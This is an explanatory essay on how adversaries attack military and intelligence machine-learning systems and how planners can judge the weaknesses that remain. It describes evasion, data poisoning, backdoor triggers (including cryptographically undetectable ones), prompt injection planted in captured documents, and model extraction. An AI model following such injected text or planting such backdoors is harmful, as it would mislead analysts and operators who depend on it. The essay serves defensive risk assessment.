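# When machine-learning weaknesses should limit military and intelligence use

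## Machine-learning weaknesses and the choice a defence planner faces

In machine learning (ML), developers fit software's behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. Armed forces and intelligence services want this software for jobs such as sorting surveillance imagery, forecasting supplies and finding targets. But it has weaknesses that an enemy can exploit and that developers often cannot remove. Policymakers therefore have to decide when an ML system is safe to deploy and when the risks are too great, as Andrew Lohn wrote in *Hacking AI* (2020), a primer for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

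Lohn thought the risk of using machine learning would be acceptable in some cases and unacceptable in others. He did not want armed forces to give the technology up, since conventional software has vulnerabilities too. In each case, the planner has to judge the residual vulnerability, meaning a weakness that an adversary could still exploit after developers have applied the available fixes. Besides accepting or rejecting the system as proposed, a planner can use it for a less critical task, connect it to fewer other systems, or require a person's approval before it acts.

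### How developers train and use a model

The core of such a system is the model, a set of adjustable numbers, or parameters. In training, a program works through examples, such as drone photographs that analysts have labelled, and adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match the labels. The program cannot distinguish useful patterns from accidental ones. If most photographs of cows show grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes a US intelligence research programme on sabotaged models. It calls such shortcuts "natural" Trojans because an enemy can potentially exploit them just as if someone had planted them.

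After training, developers either freeze the parameters or keep updating them while the model is in use. Either way, the model is one part of a larger system. In Lohn's example of a self-driving car, one model may handle video and another radar, while a third combines their outputs into a decision that a driver can overrule. An enemy can interfere with the training data, with what the sensors pick up later, or with both.

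### The main attacks

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model produces the wrong output. Lohn ran one on a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown. A common image classifier labelled the original a castle with 85.8 per cent confidence. After changes that a person would struggle to notice, it labelled the picture a triceratops with 99.9 per cent confidence. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. However, Lohn had an exact copy of the model, which an enemy might lack.

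In war, evasion can be much cruder. Satellite images from 2023 show Russian bombers at Engels air base with car tyres laid across their wings. The Defense Post (2024) reported that Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, later said the tyres make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. It is less clear how well this works against a real missile, and The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* described the tactic's efficacy as unknown.

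Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Suppose a military network relies on an ML filter to catch malicious software, and the filter keeps learning from the files it sees. Lohn describes how an attacker could first circulate harmless files that resemble a malicious one. The filter would learn that such files are safe and later let the malicious one through.

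A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Attackers usually plant one by poisoning the training data. IARPA, the agency behind TrojAI, gives the example of a model that separates possible soldiers from civilians by their clothing. After sabotage, it treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. In a demonstration image from NIST, the US standards institute, a detector misses a plane parked beside a red X. Because the trigger rarely appears in normal conditions, the sabotaged model does well in ordinary tests, and its owner has no reason to suspect it.

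Prompt injection is text placed in material that a language model reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the CV for interview. An intelligence cell that uses a language model to summarise captured documents could be deceived in the same way. An enemy who expects to lose some files could plant a line in one of them telling the model to omit a certain unit, and the analyst would get a summary without it. The stakes are higher when the model is an agent, meaning that it is connected to tools that let it act as well as answer, because the planted line can then trigger any action the tools allow.

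Finally, an enemy may want to steal the model or its training data. An attacker who records enough of a model's inputs and outputs can build a close copy, which is called model extraction. Outputs can also reveal training data. A model tends to be more confident about examples it was trained on, so unusual confidence about a record suggests that the record was in the training set. If the developers used classified reports, revealing even that is a leak. In war, an enemy may also get the model more directly, by capturing a system that runs it. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) includes among the risks to deployed military systems that an enemy who seizes one could learn the model's architecture and weights (its trained parameters). Stealing a model is often a step towards evading it. Lohn compares his own position in the Healy Hall test to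 that of someone who has recovered a crashed spy drone and can use it to design camouflage against similar drones.

### What kind of damage each attack does

Security specialists divide harm into three kinds: damage to integrity (wrong results), confidentiality (leaked information) and availability (a system that runs slowly or stops). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards institute, uses almost the same division, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. The table follows its classification.

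| Attack | What the attacker needs | Main damage |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Influence over what the sensor or model takes in | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | Control of some training data | Integrity or availability |
| Backdoor | Control of some training data (or of the model or its code), plus a way to present the trigger later | Integrity; in generative models also confidentiality |
| Prompt injection | A way to put text where the model will read it | Integrity, confidentiality or availability |
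| Theft of model or data | Many queries to the model, or a captured copy | Confidentiality |

The categories overlap, since a backdoor can also take a system out of service. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training language models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included 250 poisoned documents. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normally without it, even though the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents the attack failed. Gibberish is simple to teach a model, and the experiment does not show whether so few documents would be enough for subtler sabotage or for much larger models.

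Missions differ in which kinds of failure they can tolerate, so a planner needs to know which kind a weakness could cause. If an imagery tool stops working, analysts notice and can go back to examining the images themselves. If it gives wrong answers that go unnoticed, they may act on them for weeks. If it leaks information, no later repair can undo what the enemy has learned.

### Why this is unlike an ordinary software flaw

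A programmer can usually trace a conventional software flaw to particular lines of code, correct them and send out a patch, but an ML model may have no faulty lines to correct. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), which summarises a workshop of security and ML experts, traces the weaknesses to the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, which developers find hard to predict before training is over. The remedy may be to retrain the model, which can be expensive or even infeasible and can leave it worse at its normal work. Lohn compares these repairs to fixing a flaw in hardware. The owner may well keep the system running with a weakness that everyone involved knows about.

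David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which someone types a command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Developers can stop SQL injection completely by making the database treat whatever arrives in that field as data. They can't do the same with a language model, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, and that text includes both the developer's instructions and the enemy's document in a single stream. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

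Some attacks also need no access to the network. Waltzman and Szayna (2019), in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, cite an experiment in which turning a revolver around in a scene made a vision system label it a mousetrap, without any tampering with the system itself. If the tyres on the bombers work at all, they work the same way, and a security team watching for intruders in the missile's software would see nothing unusual.

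It can even be hard to say what counts as an attack. Musser and colleagues point out that wearing sunglasses also makes a person harder for a face-recognition system to identify, and throwing a net over a tank likewise makes it harder for a system to recognise. So a planner can't work from a complete list of flaws and tick them off as developers fix them.

Ordinary risk management still applies to ML despite these weaknesses. The workshop's participants wanted organisations to use existing risk frameworks and extend them where necessary. A weak model also does not always make the whole system weak. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that much research on attacks examines only the model, so it does not always show whether an attacker has penetrated the larger system. Lohn gives the example of a sticker that makes a car's vision model read a stop sign as a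 45 mph sign. The sticker causes a crash only if nothing else makes the car stop, and the car may also have laser sensors, a map of intersections, and the sight of other cars braking.

### What changes in national security

National-security systems, as Lohn notes, face many adversaries with ample resources and strong motives, whereas few people gain much by tricking a film recommender. A hostile state can pay for slow attacks, such as building its own copy of a model and rehearsing against it. Its intelligence services can also target the company that designed a drone when they cannot reach the drone itself. The planner therefore cannot assume that the attacker is an amateur, though how far such an opponent would get in the field is a separate question.

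Keeping a model on a classified server, with only cleared analysts seeing its outputs, makes it harder to steal, though Lohn adds that this also restricts what the model is good for. Secrecy also makes testing harder. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI released its datasets and ran a public leaderboard so that researchers outside the programme could try to find the backdoors. An agency can hardly do that with a target-recognition model trained on secret imagery. Fewer friendly researchers can therefore look for its weaknesses, while an enemy who captures a copy can study it for as long as he likes.

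An army that installs the same model in all its systems risks having them all fail together, even if the model is good. Suppose five drones search for a vehicle, and each misses it one time in ten for reasons unrelated to the others. On average, all five will miss it in one search out of 100,000. But if they all run the same model, and the enemy paints the vehicle with a pattern that the model misreads, they will all miss it, so five drones are no better than one.

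Musser and colleagues note that when units tune a model separately, an attack on one version may not work on another, which gives some protection. But developers often start from a model that someone else has published, so different systems can be based on the same model, and IARPA warns that a backdoor in it could survive adaptation. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models that go into its systems.

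### Role, access and autonomy

If the weakness remains, the planner can still limit the harm it causes by changing the system's role, access or autonomy, each of which can be set separately. The system's role is what people use its output for, from background advice to a decision that others act on. Its access is the data it can read and the tools, networks and equipment it can use. Its autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving each action.

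A hypothetical system searches drone video for missile launchers and reads written reports from friendly units. It marks suspected launchers on a map, and analysts use the marks to decide which footage to watch first. It can also send a drone back for a second look once a duty officer approves the flight.

If headquarters starts choosing strike targets from those marks, only the system's role changes. It still processes the same video and reports and has the same link to the drones, and the same officer still approves each flight. But a decoy that used to waste ten minutes of an analyst's time could now draw a missile.

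Suppose instead that the marks remain a guide for analysts, but the system starts reading social-media posts from the area. This changes who has access, because anyone with an account can now give the model text and so can attempt prompt injection, even though the analysts and the duty officer work as before.

The planner could instead keep the system's role and access the same but remove the officer's approval. The system would still read the same material and only guide analysts, but it would send drones out by itself. An enemy could then use a few convincing decoys to keep the drones busy in the wrong valley.

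A scenario from Waltzman and Szayna suggests that a system's role can matter more than its autonomy, and that keeping a person in the loop is not enough to make its weaknesses tolerable. A US tank brigade uses a computer-vision system to find targets, and the enemy tricks the system into classifying grenade flashes as cannon fire. The brigade loses six soldiers, five tanks and five fighting vehicles to its own guns. Waltzman and Szayna based the scenario on a real event, in which the tanks had no such system. In the scenario, the tank operators open fire, so people already control the guns. The system has little autonomy but a very large role, because the crews rely on it to locate the enemy. Requiring them to confirm a target by some other means before firing would have reduced that role and might have prevented the losses.

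## Which weaknesses can be fixed and which remain

A test report on an ML system may list dozens of weaknesses, and the developers will offer to deal with most of them. The planner has to judge how much each proposed fix would help. In security, remediation removes a weakness completely, while mitigation leaves it in place but makes attacks rarer or less harmful. Musser and colleagues expected organisations to rely more on mitigation with ML than with ordinary software. Some mitigations work much better than others, so it helps to sort weaknesses into three classes.

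| Class | What it means | Evidence that puts a finding here |
|---|---|---|
| Removable | Developers can eliminate the weakness and leave the system as useful as before | They can name the cause, explain why the attack cannot work without it, and show that ordinary performance has held up |
| Reducible at a cost | Attacks succeed less often, but the repair costs accuracy, speed or money | Measurements of how often attackers who knew about the repair still succeeded, and of what the system lost |
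| Built into the method | The weakness follows from how this kind of model works, so more repairs of the same kind will not remove it | A proof, an explanation of the mechanism that covers every known repair, or a run of failed repairs by competent people |

The planner should assume that a weakness will remain until someone has tested a fix, even if the developer has promised one.

The three kinds of evidence for a built-in weakness also differ in strength. A proof applies only where its assumptions hold. An explanation of the mechanism may not apply to the next kind of model, and a run of failed repairs shows only that nobody has succeeded yet. The kind of evidence the planner relied on determines which new findings should reopen the question, so it is worth recording.

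### Fixing one flaw can leave others like it

*AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) describes a flaw that the security firm Skylight Cyber found in Cylance's ML-based antivirus product. The model strongly associated certain sequences of characters with harmless files. When the researchers attached these sequences to 384 malicious files, the product classified 84 per cent as harmless. Cylance disputed Skylight's claim that this was a universal bypass, and said it had fixed the flaw soon after Skylight reported it.

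If so, that particular flaw could be removed. But the model had picked up those sequences during normal training because they helped to separate harmless files from malicious ones in the data, so a later version could pick up others. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) points out that a vendor may keep updating such a product with data from many customers. Events on a company's network could then open a gap in the defences of a government network that uses the same product.

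The planner should therefore classify an individual flaw separately from the tendency that produced it. Cylance's fix addressed one set of character sequences, and it is little evidence of how often the product will learn new ones. Musser and colleagues also note that when units tune their own versions of a central model, a mitigation that works on one version may not work on the others.

Flaws in the ordinary software around a model are easier to fix than flaws in the model itself. Suppose testers find that anyone on a headquarters network can send reports to the system that marks missile launchers on a map. The developers can require a login, and the testers can then confirm that the system rejects reports sent without one. The model doesn't change, so there is no reason to expect it to get worse at finding launchers.

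### Adversarial training and its cost

The usual defense against evasion attacks on image models is adversarial training. At each training step, the program searches for the small change to each picture that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered picture. The search slows training. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains that the method may also need more training data.

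RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares the results. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and lorries. The attacker knows the whole model and may change every colour value in a picture by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, which people barely notice. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures the model still classifies correctly. The table shows the standings in April 2026 and the leading model on RobustBench's harder list, which has 100 classes.

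| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 10 classes | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training as published in 2018, 10 classes | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best defended model, 10 classes | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best defended model, 100 classes | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Adversarial training raises robust accuracy from zero to almost three-quarters. But under attack the model still gets about one picture in four wrong, in a task far simpler than finding launchers in drone video. Progress has also slowed. The leading ten-class model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026.

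Robust accuracy can also turn out lower than first reported, because it depends on the attack the testers used. One model scored 75.28 per cent under the standard attack, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10 per cent. Another defence fell from 18.5 to 7.4 per cent, and four more on the list scored 1.35 per cent or less even under the standard attack. A planner should treat any such figure as an upper limit on the model's accuracy against an enemy with full knowledge of it.

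The table understates how much defending a model reduces its accuracy on ordinary pictures. It shows a gap of about one percentage point, but the defended model is a larger network and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with better undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, the best undefended model is right 99.5 per cent of the time, and the leading defended model makes about twelve times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures.

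Some of that gap comes from differences in network design. Bunzel compared each defended model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, and found an average loss ranging from 3.5 points on the easiest test to 17.5 on the hardest. He had to use a similar design for about half the models; with exact matches only, the range was 4 to 14 points. The undefended figures come from other people's training runs, so these comparisons are not controlled experiments. Still, only two of the models beat their undefended counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

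Tsipras and colleagues offer an explanation for the loss, using an invented task with two possible labels. One strong cue points to the right label 95 per cent of the time. Many weak cues each lean only slightly towards the right label, but their average is right more than 99 per cent of the time. An ordinary model relies on the average because it is more accurate. An attacker who can shift each weak cue by twice the amount it leans can reverse them all, so that their average points to the wrong label. A model that relies on the strong cue resists this attack, but it is wrong 5 per cent of the time even without an attack.

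There is a proof that every model for this task must trade accuracy on ordinary inputs against robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack. If a model errs on a share δ of ordinary inputs, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A model that is right on 99 per cent of ordinary inputs can therefore be right at most 19 per cent of the time under attack, and one that is right on 96 per cent at most 76 per cent. More training data would not help, because the trade-off comes from the cues themselves.

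It is less clear how far this applies to real pictures. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge the common view that people are both accurate and hard to fool, which suggests that a better model could be both for some tasks. They also found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when there were only a few training examples, though the benefit was weaker on colour photographs than on handwritten digits. This could matter to an army with few photographs of a new enemy vehicle. The developers would have to measure both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack on the army's own data.

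### Whether the exchange is worthwhile

Hoffman's second study illustrates the choice with two imaginary self-driving cars. One crashes once in a million miles but is easy to fool, and the other crashes once in 100,000 miles but is harder to fool. Over a million miles, the car that is harder to fool crashes ten times, nine more than the other. Even if it resisted every attack, it would be safer only if attacks on the other car caused more than nine crashes over the same distance. They probably would not in peacetime, but they might in a war against an enemy who has practised.

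The choice is harder in cyber defence, because the model is used to detect the enemy. Hoffman gives the example of a model that looks for malicious software communicating with its controllers. Developers can train it on disguised traffic, but it may then get worse at spotting undisguised traffic. Some attackers get through either way, so the defender has to decide which kind is more important to catch.

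Even a small remaining error rate may be too large if the enemy can keep trying. Hoffman's earlier study cites a calculation by Sven Krasser, chief scientist of the security firm CrowdStrike. If a detector stops 99 per cent of attempts, an attacker who can make 500 attempts has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting through at least once. This assumes that each attempt is independent and that nobody responds to the alarms from failed attempts. A weakness that developers have reduced to 1 per cent could therefore be tolerable in a missile seeker, which an enemy meets occasionally, but not in a filter that an enemy can probe hundreds of times.

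### A guarantee against small changes

When an attack fails against an adversarially trained model, testers can't tell whether the model is robust or the attack was too weak. Certified methods replace the test with a proof. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a proof that works for any image classifier. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs them through the classifier and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, no small change to the picture can alter it.

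To measure a change, Cohen and colleagues square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root, counting black as 0 and white as 1. The winning label is certain to stay the same for any change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the size of the noise (its standard deviation), pA is the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, and pB is the share that get the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28, and 10 per cent becomes −1.28.

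The formula assumes the worst possible classifier. Suppose the classifier labels 90 per cent of the noisy copies "launcher" and the other 10 per cent "lorry". The copies form a cloud centred on the original picture. When an enemy changes the picture, the whole cloud moves, and some copies leave the region that the classifier labels "launcher". Nobody knows the shape of that region, so Cohen and colleagues use the shape that would lose copies fastest, which is a region with a flat boundary at right angles to the cloud's path.

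Since 90 per cent of the cloud starts on the launcher side, the wall must be 1.28 standard deviations (1.28σ) from the cloud's centre. The vote is tied when the centre reaches the wall, because half the copies are then on each side. The enemy must therefore move the picture by at least 1.28σ to change the result. With more than two labels, the winner's share falls as the runner-up's rises. In the worst case they meet halfway between their two starting positions on the bell curve, so the formula halves the difference between those positions.

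If σ is 0.5, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. An enemy could reach that limit by changing one pixel by about 163 brightness steps out of 255, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 steps each. No change smaller than R, however cleverly chosen, would alter the label.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With a radius of 0.5, they certified a correct label for 49 per cent of the pictures, and the model was right on 67 per cent of unaltered ones. With a radius of 3, those figures fell to 12 and 44 per cent. Later methods do better, with Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certifying correct labels for 71 per cent at a radius of 0.5 in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022).

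Certification is also slow, because the program has to estimate the shares from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture to keep the chance of a false certificate below 0.1 per cent, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. With only 100 copies they could get a label, though not a certificate, in 0.15 seconds. The program gives no label when the vote is too close, so an attacker who cannot produce a wrong label may still be able to stop the system from giving any label by forcing close votes.

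The larger problem for a planner is that enemies rarely limit themselves to small changes in pixel values. Suppose the tyres on a bomber's wings alter 1,000 pixels by 100 steps each. By Cohen's measure that is a change of about 12.4, nearly twenty times the radius in the example. Camouflage netting, smoke and fresh paint would often far exceed that radius too. So would a different viewing angle, even without an attack, because many pixels change at once when an object turns or shifts in the frame. Tsipras and colleagues list rotations, shifts and smooth distortions as separate kinds of change, and say that the right set to defend against depends on the task.

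Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote shares alone cannot support a larger guarantee, because some classifier with the same shares fails just beyond the radius. A given model may well handle tyres and netting, but the planner would need field tests to know. The certificate also guarantees only that the label will stay the same within the radius, so a launcher that the model initially misclassified as a lorry will still be misclassified.

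### What happened in Go

Even a highly skilled model can make serious mistakes that an enemy could find. The board game Go is a good test of this because programs play it far better than any person, the rules never change, and mistakes can't come from blurred sensors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

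The attacking program was a poor Go player that human amateurs could beat. It won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not recognise the danger until it was too late. The attack also worked on other strong programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. KataGo had become superhuman by playing against itself, and such positions rarely came up in those games. Ordinary opponents did not create them either, so KataGo's average results were excellent.

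KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. The defences stopped some of the known attacks, but new attackers trained against each defended program won between 78 and 91 per cent of their games. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring.

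Hoffman's earlier study describes a similar pattern in other simulated games, where programs trained against one adaptive opponent learned to beat that opponent but remained vulnerable to a new one. The failed repairs in the Go experiments show that a planner can't infer worst-case reliability from average skill, even when the average is superhuman, though they don't prove that a robust Go program is impossible. However, the attackers could practise against KataGo as much as they liked, an advantage that an army might be able to deny its enemy.

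### Why language models confuse documents with orders

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions and the enemy's document as one stream of text. Developers can mark where the document begins and train the model to ignore any instructions after that point. This makes the model less likely to follow the enemy's instructions, but doesn't rule it out, because the model processes the mark as more input.

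This is why David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem. Engineers have removed similar flaws elsewhere by forcing a system to treat data and instructions differently. His examples are the fix for SQL injection and a feature of some ARM processors that tags each piece of memory with its purpose and enforces the separation. The proposed fixes for prompt injection include software that detects attacks, training that prioritizes the developer's instructions, and markers around untrusted text. He thinks they all try to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has none. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an order in endless ways.

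He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for the outsider. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but he argues that they can't fully fix a language model. Engineers should therefore make attacks less likely and limit what a successful attack can do. If the remaining risk is too great for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

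Developers have nevertheless made such attacks much less likely to work. In *Mitigating the Risk of Prompt Injections in Browser Use*, Anthropic (2025) reported an attack success rate of about 1 per cent for its model Claude Opus 4.5 against an attacker that adapted its attempts, and said this was still a meaningful risk. OpenAI, writing about its own browser agent in December 2025, said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

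These results are compatible with David C's argument, since he expects the rate to fall but not to reach zero. The planner should therefore classify prompt injection as built into the method and record the current attack success rate separately, because that number will change with each new model. The argument applies only to language models as developers build them now. If someone designed a useful model that processed instructions and documents by separate routes, the planner would have to reconsider the classification.

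Armies employ clerks even though people also fall for forged orders, which is a reason not to demand perfection from a model. But an enemy who finds a sentence that fools one copy of a model can expect it to work on many identical copies, and can practice in private beforehand. A clerk who receives a strange order may also call someone to check it.

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Developers can in principle undo data poisoning by deleting the training examples an enemy planted and retraining the model, but finding those examples is difficult. Hoffman's earlier study describes an experiment in which researchers tampered with 1 per cent of a malware classifier's training data. The classifier then labelled malicious files as harmless 97 per cent of the time when they carried features the researchers had chosen.

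Collecting more training data may not protect a model against planted documents, at least when the attack is simple sabotage. It would help if an attacker always had to plant a fixed percentage of the data, because one per cent of ten million files is 100,000, which few attackers could plant unnoticed. But in an experiment by Souly and colleagues, the same 250 documents were enough at every size of model they tried. Collecting more clean text would not have diluted the attack, and it would have made the planted documents harder to find.

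Developers could also look for the backdoor in the finished model instead of in the data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this can fail completely. They consider a customer who hires a dishonest contractor to train a model and examines the model before using it. The contractor wants to be able to change the model's output whenever he likes.

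Their most general result applies to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, codes that let a computer check who sent a message. The contractor adds hidden code to the model that looks for a valid signature in the fine detail of each input. If the code finds one, the model gives the output the contractor wants. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. Only the contractor has the secret key needed to produce a signature. Someone who can only feed inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, so if the signature scheme is secure, no feasible amount of testing will find an input on which the model misbehaves.

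A customer who can read the model's internals might notice the signature check. Another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues leaves no such trace. The contractor follows a standard training procedure but secretly chooses the random numbers it starts from. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the parameters and the training data. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem related to modern cryptography is hard to solve, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

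This stronger result covers only some simple kinds of model, such as random Fourier features, and not the deep networks in a modern targeting system. Neither result shows that real saboteurs would be this careful, and a detector may well catch a cruder method. The signature in the general construction also depends on exact digital values, which a drone's camera would probably not reproduce. An attacker would then need a different trigger or a way to insert the altered file after the image is captured.

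The theorem still shows that a clean test result cannot by itself prove that an outsider's model has no backdoor. The customer has to rely partly on knowing who trained the model, on what data and under whose supervision, or arrange the system so that a triggered backdoor could do little harm. Randomized smoothing offers some protection, because Cohen's proof assumes nothing about the model inside it. If the customer runs the noisy vote himself, a trigger smaller than the certified radius can't change the label, even if a dishonest contractor trained the model. A red X painted beside an aircraft would almost certainly exceed that radius, so the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

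## What a capable adversary could do in the field

A weakness that remains after repair matters only if an adversary can exploit it, so the planner has to describe the adversary. "A sophisticated state actor" is too vague for testers to know whether to give their mock attackers a copy of the model or some paint. The table shows the detail testers need, using the example of the hypothetical system that marks missile launchers on a map from drone video.

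| What to specify | An entry specific enough to test |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep one parked launcher off the map for six hours of daylight |
| Knowledge of the model | Knows which published model the developers started from, but lacks the parameters of the adapted version |
| Ability to query or copy it | Cannot send pictures to the real system, but can send any number to the published model |
| Reach into data and suppliers | Can post pictures on websites from which the developers collect data; has nobody inside the contractor |
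| Control over the physical scene | Has nets, paint, smoke and 20 plywood decoys; cannot choose the drone's height or angle |
| Number of attempts | Can try a new disguise every night, and learns that one has failed when a drone returns for a second look |
| Willingness to wait | Would save a disguise that works for the first day of an offensive |

An enemy with an exact copy of the model can test attacks on it until one works, and may then need only one attempt in the field. Without a copy, he has to learn from attempts in the field, so his progress depends on whether he can see the results. If a drone comes back each time a disguise fails, he learns every night whether his disguise worked, but he may learn very little from even thirty attempts if nothing visible happens.

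The description should also include the resources each action would require. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, advised planners to ask whether the enemy wants to interfere with the mission, what it could plausibly do to the system's output, and what resources that would take. Planners should then ask how the defender could respond and what resources the response would take.

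A trick may work only once. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers can easily retrain a model against a particular trick after someone notices it. An enemy who understands this and is willing to wait won't use an effective one on a routine patrol. Months without a visible attack are therefore weak evidence that the system is safe.

One description of the adversary is rarely enough. A militia may have paint but no machine-learning engineers, while a state may have both, plus a captured drone. The planner can write a description of each adversary and revise it when something changes, such as when a drone carrying the model crashes behind enemy lines.

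### Attacking a model the enemy does not have

An enemy who lacks the model can build a substitute. He collects pictures of the same kinds of object, labels them, trains his own model and searches for changes that make it fail. Then he tries those changes on the real model, and if they work there too, the attack has transferred.

An attack built against one model often works on others because models trained for the same job tend to pick up the same cues. In Tsipras and colleagues' invented task, an attacker who reversed the weak cues would beat any ordinarily trained model, even one he had never seen.

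Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker's knowledge matters. They trained a simple classifier on the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs, and it classified 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it five times, giving the attacker different information each time.

| What the attacker had | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the model | 8% |
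| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The network's design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Researchers call an attack made with an exact copy of the model "white-box" and one made with no inside knowledge "black-box". The two differed by only ten percentage points here. Even the black-box attack reduced the classifier to not much better than guessing, which would score 10 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate an enemy with a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 per cent.

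These figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve in the field. In the tests, the attacker could digitally alter every pixel, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 pictures may be so alike that a substitute model comes out very similar to the real one. A model trained on secret radar images could be much harder to imitate. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the US Department of Defense run the same comparison on the models it uses.

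Secrecy still makes an attack slower and more expensive. The enemy has to find and label his own data, train a model and guess at the system's design. The guess may not be hard, because engineers tend to use similar designs for similar jobs. Secrecy also leaves him unsure whether the attack will work. That uncertainty matters most if he has saved a disguise for the first day of an offensive, because the operation would depend on a disguise he could not test against the real system.

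Replacing a stolen model is difficult. Zhang and colleagues considered training several models on separate parts of the data and keeping the spares in reserve. With the data split three ways, each model was weaker, and the black-box attack reduced accuracy to between 10 and 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for one model trained on all the data. They thought the method might be advisable only when theft of the model was very likely.

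### What commercial and open models give away

An adversary has less to guess if the military system was built from a commercial or open model. Anyone can download an open model's parameters, and anyone with an account can query a commercial model, so the adversary can practise on a model closely related to the system he wants to defeat.

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that this exposure may be reason enough to keep military systems separate from commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models that other developers adapt. It says an attacker can always construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models, so an attack could bypass whatever training or safeguards a military customer adds. "Always" seems too strong, since Musser and colleagues noted that tuning gives some protection. But an enemy who can test thousands of attacks on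 the parent model needs only one of them to work on the tuned version.

An adversary could also attack a model through its training data or the people who work on it. Developers train these models on text and pictures from across the web, where an enemy can plant material. They also employ many people to label data and rate the model's answers, and any of these workers could sabotage the model. Khlaaf and colleagues object that armed forces normally require traceability, a record of everything that went into a system, which commercial developers cannot supply. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

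Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy who can observe a model's outputs could extract information from it even if it was built only for the military. To describe the adversary, the planner needs to know which parent model the developers used, where the data came from and who labelled it. If any of this is unknown, it is prudent to assume that the enemy could have reached that part of the supply chain.

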